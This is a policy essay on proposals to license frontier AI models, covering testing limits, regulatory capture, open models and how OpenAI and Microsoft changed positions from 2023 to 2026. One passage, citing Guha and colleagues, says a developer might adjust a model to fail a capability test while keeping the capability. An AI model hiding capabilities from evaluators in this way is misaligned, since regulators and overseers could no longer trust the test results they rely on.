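Drug regulators often rely on indirect evidence too. They may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Testing whether a model can answer difficult questions about viruses is similar, because it only indirectly measures whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Doctors can check later whether the patients lived longer, but no responsible scientist would check the AI test by letting people try to start an epidemic.

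Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A regulator has good reason to refuse a licence if a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a new weapon. But if the tester fails, the regulator learns only that this tester failed with these methods. A deployment licence based on a clean test result would imply more safety than the evidence supported.

A development licence may be easier to judge, even though fewer industries use one. An inspector can check whether a developer protects its model weights, keeps an incident register and assesses risks before training, without having to predict everything the model can do. These checks would reduce the risk of theft and carelessness but would not show whether the finished model was safe to release.

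### Principles first, detailed rules later

Schuett and colleagues proposed that regulation begin with principles while tests are still unsettled. A principle sets a goal, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and leaves the method to the developer, whereas a rule specifies exactly what the developer must do, such as following a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage companies to do only the listed tasks. Principles are more adaptable, but a company can't be sure what the regulator will accept.

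"Frontier AI Regulation" recommended starting mainly with principles. Some rules could come immediately, such as a list of the information that developers must report about their models. Before releasing a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case showing that the model was safe enough, a requirement Marcus had also wanted. Regulators would examine the safety case closely with help from outside experts, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As regulators gained experience, they could replace more of the principles with detailed rules.

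Starting with principles and moving to specific rules later assumes that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write rules for them. That seems right in general, since a reader can often spot a weak argument without being able to write a strong one. But the developer would know far more about its model than the regulator and would choose which evidence to present. Schuett and colleagues therefore wanted governments to hire experts urgently. They also acknowledged that nuclear regulation in the United States developed in the opposite order, from concrete rules towards principles.

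A refusal based on a principle is also harder to defend against a developer's challenge than one based on a failed test, especially when the delay is costing the company millions of dollars a day. A failed test is a clearer reason than an unconvincing argument. The regulator would need a published procedure and an independent appeal, and the 2023 paper described neither.

The FDA gained its present powers over decades. A 1906 law let the US government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block most new ones in advance. The government began reviewing new drugs before sale in the 1930s, and it did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet, but that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements. They also see a danger in waiting, because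 a severe enough accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

In July 2024, the AI Now Institute thought any US system of pre-release checks was "a distant prospect". Two years later, a White House executive order had set up a process for evaluating frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of vetting, said the process might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice.

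According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks because of safety concerns and came back with new restrictions. OpenAI delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato is hostile to regulation, so its account should be treated with caution. Officials may have had criteria that they did not publish, but a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell what to fix.

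## Would licensing have favoured the companies that proposed it?

The day after Altman testified, Alex Ratner, who ran the data company Snorkel AI, called Altman's licensing plan "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". Ratner accepted that the risks were serious, but said that the cost of training already confined large models to a few technology giants and that early regulation would make their lead permanent, according to BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). In the same article, Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the analytics company Dataiku, welcomed licensing, provided that it could keep pace with innovation. Both men had commercial interests. Douetteau's company sold software for using AI, so a licence for the largest models would probably not have affected it.

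A licence could help established companies by letting them shape the rules, costing their small rivals more, restricting free models, or sending business to approved datacentres. The evidence differs for each.

### One cost, different budgets

Much of the cost of a licence doesn't depend on the applicant's size. Suppose that testing, outside audits and a security inspection cost $2 million for every model. No regulator has set such a figure, and it serves here only as an illustration. The burden on a developer is:

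share = compliance cost ÷ training budget

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million. The Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Its developer used 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they found. Their estimate assumed a bulk discount.

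| Training budget | Illustrative compliance cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $1 million | $2 million | 200% |

The small developer would spend twice as much on the licence as on the model. Waiting would also hurt it more, since a company with only one product earns nothing while the agency reviews its application.

Altman, Microsoft and the July paper all proposed exempting small developers, which was a good answer in 2023. Falcon's chips could have performed at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days, about 1/160 of the July paper's example threshold of 10^26. Anyone who crossed that threshold would have spent roughly $100 million on compute, so only the first row of the table would have applied.

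The exemption weakens if the threshold falls as algorithms improve, as the July paper suggested it might. If they improve threefold a year, a training run at the threshold costs about $3.7 million after three years, and the same $2 million licence equals 54 per cent of that cost. A fixed threshold would spare small firms but miss increasingly capable models, so the regulator can't fully protect both small firms and the public with a single threshold.

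Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that governments subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. Paying the full $2 million for each of 20 developers would cost $40 million, less than half the price of one large training run in 2023. The subsidy would not compensate developers for delay, though, and its cost would grow with the number of firms above the threshold.

Congress could also have based licensing on company size. In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would have required licences only for "dominant" platforms, defined by their monthly users and annual sales. Such a rule burdens incumbents but not new entrants. Its weakness, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, is that it would have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, the product that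 started the debate.

### Who would know enough to write the rules?

Microsoft told governments that it and other leading developers "will need to" share their specialised knowledge to help define the licensing threshold. This was probably true, because in 2023 few people outside those companies had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4. But the threshold would also determine which companies bore the burden of licensing, and each company helping to define it would know whether a proposed threshold covered its own models and its rivals' models.

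Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an agency that relies on a company's engineers to explain what is possible may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as capture. They also thought that if it succeeded, the companies would have more power in later debates, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

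Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. They warned that rules informed by private expertise could lean towards industry "to the detriment of society", and they listed precautions:

- The regulator should involve many kinds of interest group when it writes rules.
- It should use independent experts and reassess its rules regularly.
- Officials should have to wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated.
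- Staff should rotate between roles.

"Frontier AI Regulation", published in July 2023, also called for governments to seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before adopting any of its proposals. Precautions such as cooling-off periods and staff rotation are standard, but some conflict with the need for expertise. An engineer who could earn far more at a leading laboratory may refuse a government job that bars her from returning to one for two years. A rotation rule moves people on just as they start to understand a company's tests. The paper also called for governments to invest in hiring AI experts, and without that money the other precautions would achieve little.

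Licensing in medicine gives some support to the critics. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. This is a correlation, and states with strong medical lobbies may differ in other ways. Still, it is consistent with the critics' charge, since existing practitioners asked for requirements that newcomers would have to meet.

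### Would open models survive?

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, compete with models sold through an API because customers can run them without paying for each use. Howard wrote that by July 2023 the best open language models matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones but not GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. A licence that no open model could obtain would protect companies that sell access to closed models.

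Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, wrote his essay as a critical review of the July paper, whose authors thank him for feedback in their acknowledgements. He argued that a model cannot be both openly released and guaranteed safe, because a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can ensure that every owner will use it well. If a regulator demands that guarantee, he argued, only a controlled service like ChatGPT can provide it.

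Anderljung and colleagues called open-sourcing "an important public good" that makes AI cheaper, helps academics and lets the public hold developers to account. But for frontier models, they thought it might be wise to hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible". They compared this to the way cybersecurity researchers keep a flaw secret while the affected company prepares a fix.

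The comparison with software flaws overlooks how long the secrecy lasts. A flaw can be published once the company has fixed it, usually within months. The developer of an open model can't repair copies that other people hold, and users can remove safeguards with further training, so the model's release may be delayed permanently unless society develops defences against the dangerous ability. A permanent delay may still be right for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would exclude open developers from the most capable part of the market, whatever the regulator intended.

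Defenders of open models also argue that openness can make AI safer. Stanford and Princeton researchers, whom Howard quotes, told the US government that outsiders can find security vulnerabilities more easily in open models, and that restricting who may build foundation models could create single points of failure. Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of thousands of applications built on GPT-3.5, all exposed to the same flaw. They also worried that employers who screened job applications with the same model might all reject the same person.

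Even a registration rule could do harm. Guha and colleagues observed that much of what the public knew about large models came from open projects and independent research, so burdening those researchers would reduce the information that registration is meant to collect. The damage depends on where the threshold is set. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that academics and small developers would fall below it, in which case they would have lost little at first.

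The danger an open model adds depends on what people could already find without it. In 2023, MIT researchers had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia, and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. The comparison is a useful check on the models of that time, but it can't settle the question for later ones. It also applies the July paper's own test of how much a model adds.

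### Licensed datacentres and Microsoft

Microsoft already owned the kind of datacentre that its plan would have licensed, so requiring developers to use approved operators would have sent some of them to Microsoft.

The operators most likely to lose out under licensing were small cloud companies, university computing centres and volunteers. Howard described projects that would let people train a model together on computers spread around the world, and claimed that gamers owned more computing capacity than AI developers used. It is hard to see how a regulator could license so many home computers.

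Microsoft's proposal that cloud companies report large training runs raises another problem, because they would have to watch their customers' usage closely, and some of those customers would be competitors. Cloud companies already see some of this information, but a legal duty would give them a reason to collect more. A government could limit the harm by requiring them to keep compliance records away from the staff who develop and sell the companies' own models, though the blueprint does not propose this.

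Microsoft replied that a developer could qualify for a licence to run its own infrastructure. The licences would not have created a legal monopoly, which answers the strongest version of the charge. Cost would still have been an obstacle to training, though less so to running a finished model, which according to Microsoft "does not require the same highly specialized infrastructure". Several companies could probably have offered licensed hosting, though fewer could have offered training.

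Microsoft also called for academics and non-profits to have far more computing resources. If some of these came from public datacentres with their own licences, researchers would not have to depend on a commercial provider. This would help universities more than start-ups.

Licensing would have given large cloud companies some advantage, but they would also have paid for new security and monitoring. Whether they gained overall would have depended on how much of that cost they could pass on to customers. Customers would have found it hard to refuse higher prices with only a few licensed suppliers to choose from.

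### The power of whoever holds the full model

Howard's main objection was about power, not just market share. A company that holds a model's weights can study them, retrain the model and use it without restrictions, while everyone else gets only the access the company allows. He argued that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few organisations with full access could become more powerful than any state. A licensing board would then decide who could join them.

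He argued that if progress stalls, licensing is unnecessary and may help some companies capture a valuable market, which society can survive. If progress continues, licensing does its worst damage, because the more dangerous a model is, the more power a licence to own it confers. This argument is awkward for supporters of licensing because it starts from their own premise that future models will be dangerous.

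Howard wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in medicine, and to require disclosure and safety checks before anyone connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. He thought developing a model couldn't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He overlooked developers' own use of unreleased models, which was one of the July paper's reasons for development licences.

Howard argued that wide access to powerful AI would favour defenders, because most people would use it to create and protect. This is plausible in software, where one programmer can find a flaw and everyone can install the repair, but less plausible for a new biological virus, which could spread for months before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between attack and defence among the questions they could not answer, and their disagreement with Howard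 depends largely on that balance.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that a licensing regime "could have the effect of centralizing power" in the licensed companies. It called for governments to be able to stop abuses of market dominance, and to support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems. Competition law could deal with a licensed company that overcharged customers or cut off a rival. But it is a weak tool against the imbalance Jeremy Howard feared, in which companies keep the full model and share only a safe version, because a company that does this may be doing exactly what its licence requires.

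Leaving development unlicensed wouldn't disperse that power by itself, because someone would still have to pay to train a leading model and then choose to give it away. In May 2023 US Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan warned that a handful of businesses already controlled the "necessary raw materials" that start-ups needed for AI, as Prakash reported. She worried that too little regulation would leave them in control.

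### Can a licence be unenforceable and still keep rivals out?

Critics often said both that governments could not enforce licences and that licences would crush competition. These claims are in tension, because a licensing rule that nobody obeyed would not protect established companies from competitors.

The argument that licensing would be hard to enforce is based on falling training costs. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, training an image-recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. If costs fell threefold each year, as in the earlier example, it would take just over four years. They concluded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible than licensing all models, but would at most "buy a few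 years of time" before too many people could afford to build one.

Guha and colleagues added examples of how regulated companies behave. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer might similarly adjust a model to fail a capability test while keeping the capability. Rules for registries can also go unenforced. A study of US clinical trials found that almost 55 per cent of its sample had broken federal reporting rules, yet officials avoided imposing penalties that could reach thousands of dollars a day. Developers had already shared more than 120,000 models on the website Hugging Face, so a rule covering even a small fraction of them could have overwhelmed a new agency.

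A licensing law could remove honest competitors and leave dangerous ones, because a start-up with investors and an office would apply for a licence while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory might not. In 2023, however, hardly any criminals could have spent $100 million on a training run, and the law would have bound most of the organisations that could. Licensing would have protected both the public and incumbents most in those first years, and less as training became cheaper.

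### Google and other developers who disagreed

Google did not ask for licensing, which is evidence against the idea that licensing simply served large developers. In a policy paper published in May 2023, it recommended that governments direct "sectoral regulators" to update their existing oversight and apply it to AI. A bank regulator would deal with AI in banking, for example, and a health regulator with AI in hospitals. In comments to the US Commerce Department the next month, Google said it would rather have a central body such as NIST advise those regulators than have a "Department of AI". IBM also preferred that governments regulate uses of AI.

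Microsoft's blueprint quoted Google's recommendation with approval because the two companies agreed about applications, but Microsoft wanted a new agency for the underlying models. Google could easily have afforded a licence, so its position counts against the idea that the industry was acting together. It doesn't show that Google was less self-interested, since a company with many AI products may prefer regulators it already knows to a new one that could refuse a release.

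There were good independent reasons for Google's approach. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict agencies with existing authority over AI. The FDA approved 950 AI medical devices between 1995 and August 2024, so it had expertise that a new agency would lack. Guha and colleagues explained that tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as car crash tests do, and nobody knows all the uses of a foundation model in advance. But this uncertainty also counts against relying only on sector regulators, since none of them would be responsible for a dangerous ability that belonged to no sector.

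Other developers objected on principle. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, compared a licence to write code with a licence to write or speak. The comparison has some legal basis, because US courts have given software some protection as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concluded that the First Amendment might protect model algorithms or outputs to some degree but would not rule out regulation. It also found that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquired a legal interest in its model, which matters if an agency wants to withdraw a licence. Very few programmers would have needed a licence under Altman's plan, so Sweeney's comparison describes a much broader law.

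### What licensing has done in other industries

Drug approval is the usual example of a costly barrier. One study of 63 new medicines put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion, and Guha and colleagues cite the industry's high barriers to entry and limited competition. But the $1.141 billion covers all research and development, much of which a company would have to do even without a regulator, so it doesn't isolate the cost of getting approval.

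A more relevant study, of high-risk medical devices, found that new kinds of device that had gone through the FDA's strictest review faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. Expensive factories and patents may explain part of this. AI developers face a similar barrier, because the cost of computing kept most companies out before anyone proposed a licence. Licensing would have added to that barrier, but nobody can say by how much.

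There is more research on licensed occupations, but it is further removed from AI. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations and lowered the wages of comparable workers without licences. Other studies found that care improved when states began licensing health occupations, including midwives. Some evidence also suggests that quality improves less each time requirements are tightened further.

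Licensing has sometimes been used to exclude people. Guha and colleagues cite one account in which licence requirements in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies in unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of African Americans in those fields.

These results suggest that the effects of licensing depend on what it requires. Basic requirements in an unregulated field may improve safety, while each further requirement is more likely to protect existing licence holders. The comparison with AI is loose, because a plumber's mistake harms one household and a frontier model's could harm millions. That difference may justify stricter requirements for AI, but they would be no easier for newcomers to meet.

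Licensing delays can be shortened. The FDA's median review time for drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and for standard applications it had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have saved time partly by accepting weaker evidence, so faster licensing could reduce safety.

Lighter rules can also change behaviour. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They recommended testing rules with companies in supervised experiments, known as regulatory sandboxes, before adopting licensing. Stanford HAI favoured reports of harmful incidents and independent audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a drastic increase in staff. These measures would probably burden small developers less than a licence, but they would not let a regulator stop a release.

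### Motive and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

Whether licensing would have shut out competitors or protected the public does not depend on whether Altman or Smith was sincere. Altman told the Senate that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and he repeatedly asked for small companies to be spared. Both facts are relevant to his motives, but they don't show what the rule would do.

In September 2022, eight months before the Senate hearing, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. *Time* magazine reported on the paper in June 2023, in an investigation based on this and other documents that the European Commission had released under freedom-of-information rules.

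OpenAI also opposed an amendment that could have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for authentic human work, because it thought the draft law's labelling requirements were enough. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and put a shorter list of duties on foundation models. The documents don't prove that OpenAI caused the change, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied on the same subject and members of the Parliament had their own views. OpenAI told *Time* that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers.

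Altman added to the suspicion on 24 May, eight days after his testimony. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's law but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The documents show that OpenAI resisted binding duties on products it was already selling. At the Senate hearing it supported licences for future models, which would cost it nothing until Congress had passed a law, an agency had opened and a model had crossed the licensing threshold. A company would take both positions if it were protecting its revenue, or if it honestly thought that GPT-3 was harmless and its successors were dangerous.

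The lobbying papers show what OpenAI asked for, but not which of these explanations is true. Internal emails or minutes might, but a freedom-of-information request to the Commission covers only what officials received or wrote. OpenAI's support for a specific bill that would burden its own next release would be better evidence of sincerity.

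## Did the companies keep supporting licensing after 2023?

Microsoft still supported licensing in the autumn of 2023. But by May 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning senators against requiring developers to get government approval for their models. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but said the common standards it wanted would not automatically lead to licensing.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

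On 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the Senate hearing in May, published an outline for an AI law. The first of its five parts was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would have had to register with that body if they built advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition.

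To hold a licence, a company would have had to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could have audited applicants, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might share enforcement. They also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to guard against regulatory capture.

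The senators' framework was broader than Altman's plan because it named GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Altman had said that licensing was not meant for the abilities of existing models. The framework also covered facial recognition, whereas Microsoft's blueprint would have licensed only highly capable models.

The framework was looser in another respect, because its conditions concerned how a company worked rather than what a particular model could do. A developer needed a testing programme, but the senators did not say that a model had to pass the tests, or that the oversight body could block a release or withdraw a licence. They also used "register" and "licensing" for what seems to be the same requirement, so anyone drafting a bill would have had to decide whether companies needed permission or only had to file information.

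Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm. They also wanted to make clear that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, did not apply to AI. They used the term "safety brakes" differently from Microsoft. Their examples were telling people when AI was making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

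### Smith's support in September 2023

Brad Smith testified before the same subcommittee on 12 September. He called the framework "a strong and positive step" and wrote of its licensing regime, "Microsoft supports this approach". He thought it could both protect the public and advance innovation. He argued that the risks of the most advanced models were too important, and their possible effects "too unknowable", to leave to self-regulation alone.

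Smith's support was a firmer commitment than the May blueprint because he was backing someone else's plan. He also said that Congress should replace Section 230 with rules better suited to AI, which could have exposed Microsoft to more lawsuits. That is some evidence that the company meant what it said.

Smith still wanted licences only for highly capable models. Most AI models do one job, such as translating text or recognising patterns in images, and he thought these needed no new law. Facial recognition is one such job, so he and the senators seem to have disagreed about it, though he did not say so. He also left himself some room by mentioning "a large variety of hugely important details" that Congress still had to work through.

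Congress has passed no licensing law for AI models. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in September 2024.

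### From licences to relief from state law

In 2024 California legislators passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It did not require a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill that August, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to the bill's author that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

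On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan (Lehane 2025). It proposed a partnership with the federal government in which AI companies would take part on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the government body that worked with developers on testing.

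Under the arrangement, officials would learn about the risks and abilities of new models, and could set up testing facilities on secure federal premises. Companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as the one proposed in the vetoed California bill. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law in this way, known as federal pre-emption.

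OpenAI dropped licences from its proposals on regulation without rejecting them, and asked instead for testing agreements and pre-emption of state laws. This almost reversed the incentives in Altman's 2023 plan, which would have required a company to meet safety standards to get permission to operate. Under the 2025 proposal, a company that shared information would be excused from other rules. A company that refused to take part would still have to obey state laws, but no federal agency could stop it from releasing a model.

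OpenAI complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) commented that pre-emption could eliminate them all at once. OpenAI described a narrower protection, from state rules that "focus on frontier model security", but those are the state rules closest in purpose to the licences Altman had wanted. If Congress had overridden them and replaced them with only a voluntary scheme, no law written for frontier models would have bound their developers.

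The company still worried about dangerous models and wanted the partnership to address national security risks that frontier models made worse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also thought developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they did not.

### What Altman and Smith told the Senate in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee alongside Smith. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, criticised the European Union's rules and the California bill. He then asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Cristiano Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing.

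The question was loaded, because almost anyone would object to a process described as heavy-handed. Altman could have said that a light licence for a few models would be different, but he didn't. Later he complained that OpenAI often had to launch new features without the EU because of the "long process before a model can go out" there. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) took his answer as a rejection of prior government approval. That is a fair reading, and a deployment licence requires such approval.

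He had also changed his mind about who should write the standards. In 2023 he wanted a wide range of experts to do it, but now he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, because "some policy is good". He wanted one light federal framework in place of 50 sets of state rules. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), his written statement for the hearing, focused on infrastructure and American leadership and mentioned neither licences nor a regulator.

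Smith agreed with Altman and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states, because they would "really slow innovation". He had told another Senate committee twenty months earlier that a licensing regime could advance innovation. He might have meant to allow licences for a very small class of models, as in Microsoft's blueprint, but he did not say so.

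Smith also changed how he used Microsoft's picture of AI as a stack of infrastructure, models and applications. In 2023 he used it to show where the law should place duties, with licences for the two lower layers. In *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony, Smith (2025) used a similar picture to show where the country needed to build and invest. He asked the federal government to speed up permits for datacentres and the electricity they need, telling senators that a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months, while local and state permits typically took six to nine. A datacentre licence like the one in his blueprint would have added another approval to these.

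Microsoft still wanted more from the government than OpenAI did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that Smith answered "Yes" to Cantwell's question about NIST. He reminded the senators that the United States had never passed a national privacy law, so most large American companies now followed Europe's. He said the country "must do something" to influence the rules for AI. He asked for laws or regulations that would let countries accept each other's technology, which was his 2023 idea of mutual recognition without the licence.

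### OpenAI and the White House in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI submitted Astra to the White House's new evaluation process. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capabilities on its own scale. In early September Altman called the review a "productive process" and said working closely with governments would matter more as AI advanced, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

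The review happened at the point where a deployment licence would apply, but it was voluntary. OpenAI also wrote the scale on which Astra counted as "critical", whereas under a licensing law the government would set the threshold.

A voluntary review can still delay a product, because a company may not want to defy the White House. The Cato Institute's complaint that nobody knew the criteria for the earlier delays applies here too. A licensing law would give officials more power, but it could also give developers written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which an informal review has to provide.

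OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for compulsory rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This was a change from the "purely voluntary" partnership of March 2025. But compulsory rules need not include licensing, because Congress could enforce testing and reporting with fines, without requiring prior approval. The common standards that OpenAI proposed twelve days later would not necessarily have led to licences either.

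### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the White House accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

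Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more about a model than officials who read an application, because they can watch the work as it happens. They could also raise concerns during training, when a licence required only for release would not yet apply. But their access would depend on the company's promise. Unless a law or contract gave them the power to stop a release, the company could overrule them or end the arrangement.

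Amodei's idea of coordinating the pace of progress would limit the whole industry, whereas a licensing agency judges one applicant at a time and could approve five dangerous-looking but well-documented projects in the same month. An agreement on pace would need a way to detect cheating, and it could face the same competition law problems as the growth cap that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023.

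On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Microsoft, which had backed a specific licensing plan in 2023, did not sign.

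The accord includes the independent audits that Altman asked for in 2023, along with an agency and safety standards. In his plan, though, the agency could take away a company's licence over the auditors' findings. Under the accord, a company with a bad report would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but it would keep its legal right to train and sell its models.

OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence looks more like a development licence, because it calls for safeguards to be shown at each capability threshold. But a licence would need a regulator to check those safeguards, and Altman and Brockman did not name one.

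### Did politics change their minds?

The change of government is the simplest explanation for what Altman said in May 2025. In 2023 he spoke to a subcommittee chaired by a Democrat, and senators from both parties were interested in a new agency. In 2025 he answered Cruz, who said "standards" was often a code word for regulations. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Peter Wildeford, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

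Some Democrats had also moved away from licensing. Schatz told the witnesses he did not think anybody, even on his own side, was proposing European-style approval in advance. He was speaking only about the committee, but his remark suggests that a company would have found few allies there for a licensing bill.

The change of administration does not fully explain OpenAI's positions. OpenAI opposed the California bill in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. It called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, when Trump was president and was promising not to slow AI down. A company that only wanted to please the administration would have had little reason to call for those rules.

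### Competition with China

OpenAI gave China as its main reason in March 2025. Fortune (2025) noted the submission's "frequent invocations of China". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a free model that OpenAI described as at best on par with several American ones. OpenAI concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". At the May hearing, Altman said the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and Smith called it a close race.

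In 2023, Altman supported licences despite worrying that rules might let China move ahead. DeepSeek gave him a new reason to take that worry more seriously. But OpenAI also used competition with China to argue for looser copyright rules, more datacentres and fewer state laws. Because the company used the same argument for several policies it wanted, the argument is weaker evidence of why it changed its mind about licensing.

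How much a licence would help China depends on how long the agency takes to review a model and what the companies do in the meantime. Senator Cynthia Lummis put the American lead at about six months. A three-month review might halve the lead in products that customers could buy. A review as long as the FDA's median of 10.1 months for standard drug applications would remove it. Under a deployment licence, though, the developer could keep training its next model while it waited, so its technical lead would shrink less, if at all.

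Smith's view of the race with China makes licensing delays look more harmful. He told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, and that 78 per cent of people lived outside the United States and China. Washington could require a licence for Chinese models sold in America, but it could not keep them out of Kenya or Brazil while an American model waited for approval. The disadvantage to American companies could be smaller if other countries required licences too, which is why Altman and Smith had wanted international rules in 2023.

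### Commercial interest

By 2025, OpenAI had much more to lose from a delay. Altman told the senators that ChatGPT had been "a curiosity" when he last testified and now had more than 500 million users a week. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American datacentres. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on infrastructure that financial year. The companies needed income from a steady supply of new products to pay for these investments, and a regulator that could delay a product would put that income at risk.

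Altman argued that the United States had to win with products as well as chips and models. He came close to admitting his company's interest when he added, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit", meaning that the argument suited his company.

This explanation is too flexible, because it can account for almost any position. In 2023 critics said that OpenAI wanted licences because they would keep out rivals. If commercial interest also explains why it later opposed them, something about the business must have changed. A licence may have become less useful as a barrier, since a US agency would have found it hard to control a Chinese company that gave its models away online, while OpenAI would have had to obey. This is plausible, but the public statements do not show that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

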